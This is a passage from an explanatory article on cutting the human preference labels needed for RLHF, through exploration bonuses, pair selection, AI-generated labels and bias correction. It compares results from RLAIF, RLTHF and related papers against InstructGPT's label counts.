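In one of Li and Yan's examples, there are three possible responses: A, with a reward of 1, and B and C, each with a reward of 0. If early comparisons leave out A, the method's estimates of how B and C compare with A remain uncertain, so it keeps trying B and C. But it compares them only with each other, which gives no information about A. There is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays well below the best possible result for up to exp(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the largest reward the method allows for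 and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With R = 1 and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that is more than 10²¹ rounds. This is a worst case with no prompts, so real training is unlikely to go so badly. To avoid the problem, Li and Yan compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead keep track of which kinds of comparison the judge has already made. They represent each pair as a list of numbers, ψ, taken from the model's internal activity, and add a bonus proportional to

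√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

where V summarizes the past comparisons. In the simplest case, 99 comparisons of the same kind reduce the bonus for another one to a tenth of its original size. Their method used feedback more efficiently than the other exploration methods they tested.

Better selection of pairs can also help when the set of responses is fixed. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) paired responses with similar records, as a Swiss chess tournament does with players, and also estimated how informative each comparison would be. This method did significantly better than random pairing when the number of judgments was small.

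### Model judgments in place of human ones

A developer can also use fewer human labels by having a language model make the comparisons. In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared policies trained on human labels with policies trained on labels from PaLM 2, then one of Google's leading models. The researchers showed PaLM 2 each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results, because the order affected its choices. People then judged the policies.

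| Measure | Policy trained on human labels | Policy trained on model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful responses preferred to the supervised model's | 64% | 63% |
| Responses rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant, and the model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. On these tasks, the reward model needed no human comparisons. Combining the two kinds of label did no better than using human labels alone. The researchers also had a language model score responses directly during reinforcement learning, which avoided the problem of a stale reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time.

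Later work has focused on finding the cases where a model's labels are wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's Reddit summaries, and trained a reward model on the labels. GPT-4o's label was more likely to be wrong when the reward model's scores conflicted with it or barely supported it. The researchers replaced some of these doubtful labels with human ones, retrained the reward model, and repeated this several times. They then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

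This took human labels for 6% of the conversations (about 9,700 comparisons) and 7% of the summaries (about 6,500). The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred each trained policy to the supervised model.

| Labels used for training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
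| GPT-4o, with human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Relying on GPT-4o alone lowered scores by 6.5 points on conversations and one point on summaries, compared with using the corrected human labels. Deliberately selecting the pairs for human review worked much better than choosing them at random.

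The claim that 6% to 7% of the human labels were enough is weaker than it looks, because Xu and colleagues corrected the labels with a reward model trained on all the original ones. They reversed the labels the model disagreed with, 25% for conversations and 20% for summaries, and treated the corrected set as the human answers throughout the experiment. The 9,700 human labels for conversations therefore drew on information from all 161,000 originals. A team that collected only 9,700 labels would get ordinary, inconsistent ones. Compared with the original, uncorrected human labels, GPT-4o's labels alone were only 1.8 points worse on conversations and 0.2 points worse on summaries.

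*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports good results from an even smaller set of labels, which its method extends to other pairs using a model's internal activity. In a small human evaluation on Anthropic's data, the resulting policy won 76.2% of its comparisons with one trained on 50,000 original labels, 100 times as many. This result was for IPO, which trains the policy directly on preferences without a reward model. With DPO, a more common method of the same type, the policy trained on the 50,000 labels did better. The saving therefore depends heavily on the training method, and the high win rate with IPO probably also reflects noise in the original labels.

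### The limit set by a judge's bias

Adding more model labels reduces random error but doesn't correct a consistent bias. As an invented example, a model judge picks the longer response 70% of the time, while people pick it 55% of the time. If a developer mixes 1,000 human labels with 99,000 from the model, 69.9% of the combined labels still favor the longer response.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the human labels to measure the bias. The model also labels the 1,000 pairs that people have judged, and the difference between the two sets of labels gives an estimate of its error. The method subtracts this estimate from the training loss, with an adjustment if the human-labeled responses came from a different policy. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, it performed nearly as well as training on all the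 available clean labels, though some of those labels also came from models because human ones were not available.

The correction has a limit, because a small human sample gives only a rough estimate of the bias. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that it can be better to leave some of the bias in place when the model's labels are good. With unlimited model labels, the smallest possible error in a training step is, after rearranging their formula,

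S / (n + S/B²)

Let n be the number of human labels, B the size of the model's bias, and S the random variation in the human labels' training signal that the model's labels can't predict. A method that removes all the bias has an error of at least S/n. Allowing some bias therefore helps as much as adding S/B² human labels, however large n is.

If S/B² were 2,000, a project with 1,000 human labels would do as well as one with 3,000 that removed all the bias, but a project with 33,000 would do only as well as one with 35,000, a small improvement. Halving the judge's bias would raise the bonus from 2,000 to 8,000. The formula describes the error in a single training step, not the quality of the finished policy, but it suggests that a better judge is worth more than more labels from the same judge.

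Developers can also use human labels to improve the judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a program that does this for the 40 million pairs mentioned earlier. To label a pair, the program finds similar human-labeled pairs and puts them in the judge's prompt as examples, so each human label can influence many model labels. Several models then label the pair, and the program combines their answers.

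### InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings as a requirement

The Gemma experiment doesn't justify dividing InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings by ten, to about 3,300. Its offline baseline used one random pair per prompt, whereas InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of nine covers 36 pairs, probably including some informative ones, so there is less to gain from choosing a pair carefully. Some of InstructGPT's comparisons also included responses from PPO models, which would already have provided part of the benefit of newer responses.

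In 2021, OpenAI could have collected more of its rankings on newer policies, and Ziegler and colleagues had already suggested combining batches with active selection. With these methods, OpenAI would probably have needed fewer rankings for the same result, but no experiment with human labelers shows how many fewer. Replacing most of the labelers with a model was much less realistic, because GPT-3 did not reliably follow instructions and OpenAI had no equivalent of GPT-4o to use as a judge.

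A project in 2026 can use such a judge, but its count of human labels then leaves out the human data used to train the judge. The 9,700 labels in *RLTHF* are a reasonable guide to how many a team with access to GPT-4o might have to buy, subject to the problem with the corrected labels. They don't show that the same number would have been enough for a team starting with only GPT-3.

None of these methods reduces the number of demonstrations, of which InstructGPT used 12,725. Asghari and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* all started reinforcement learning or preference training from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so their reductions apply only to InstructGPT's rankings.
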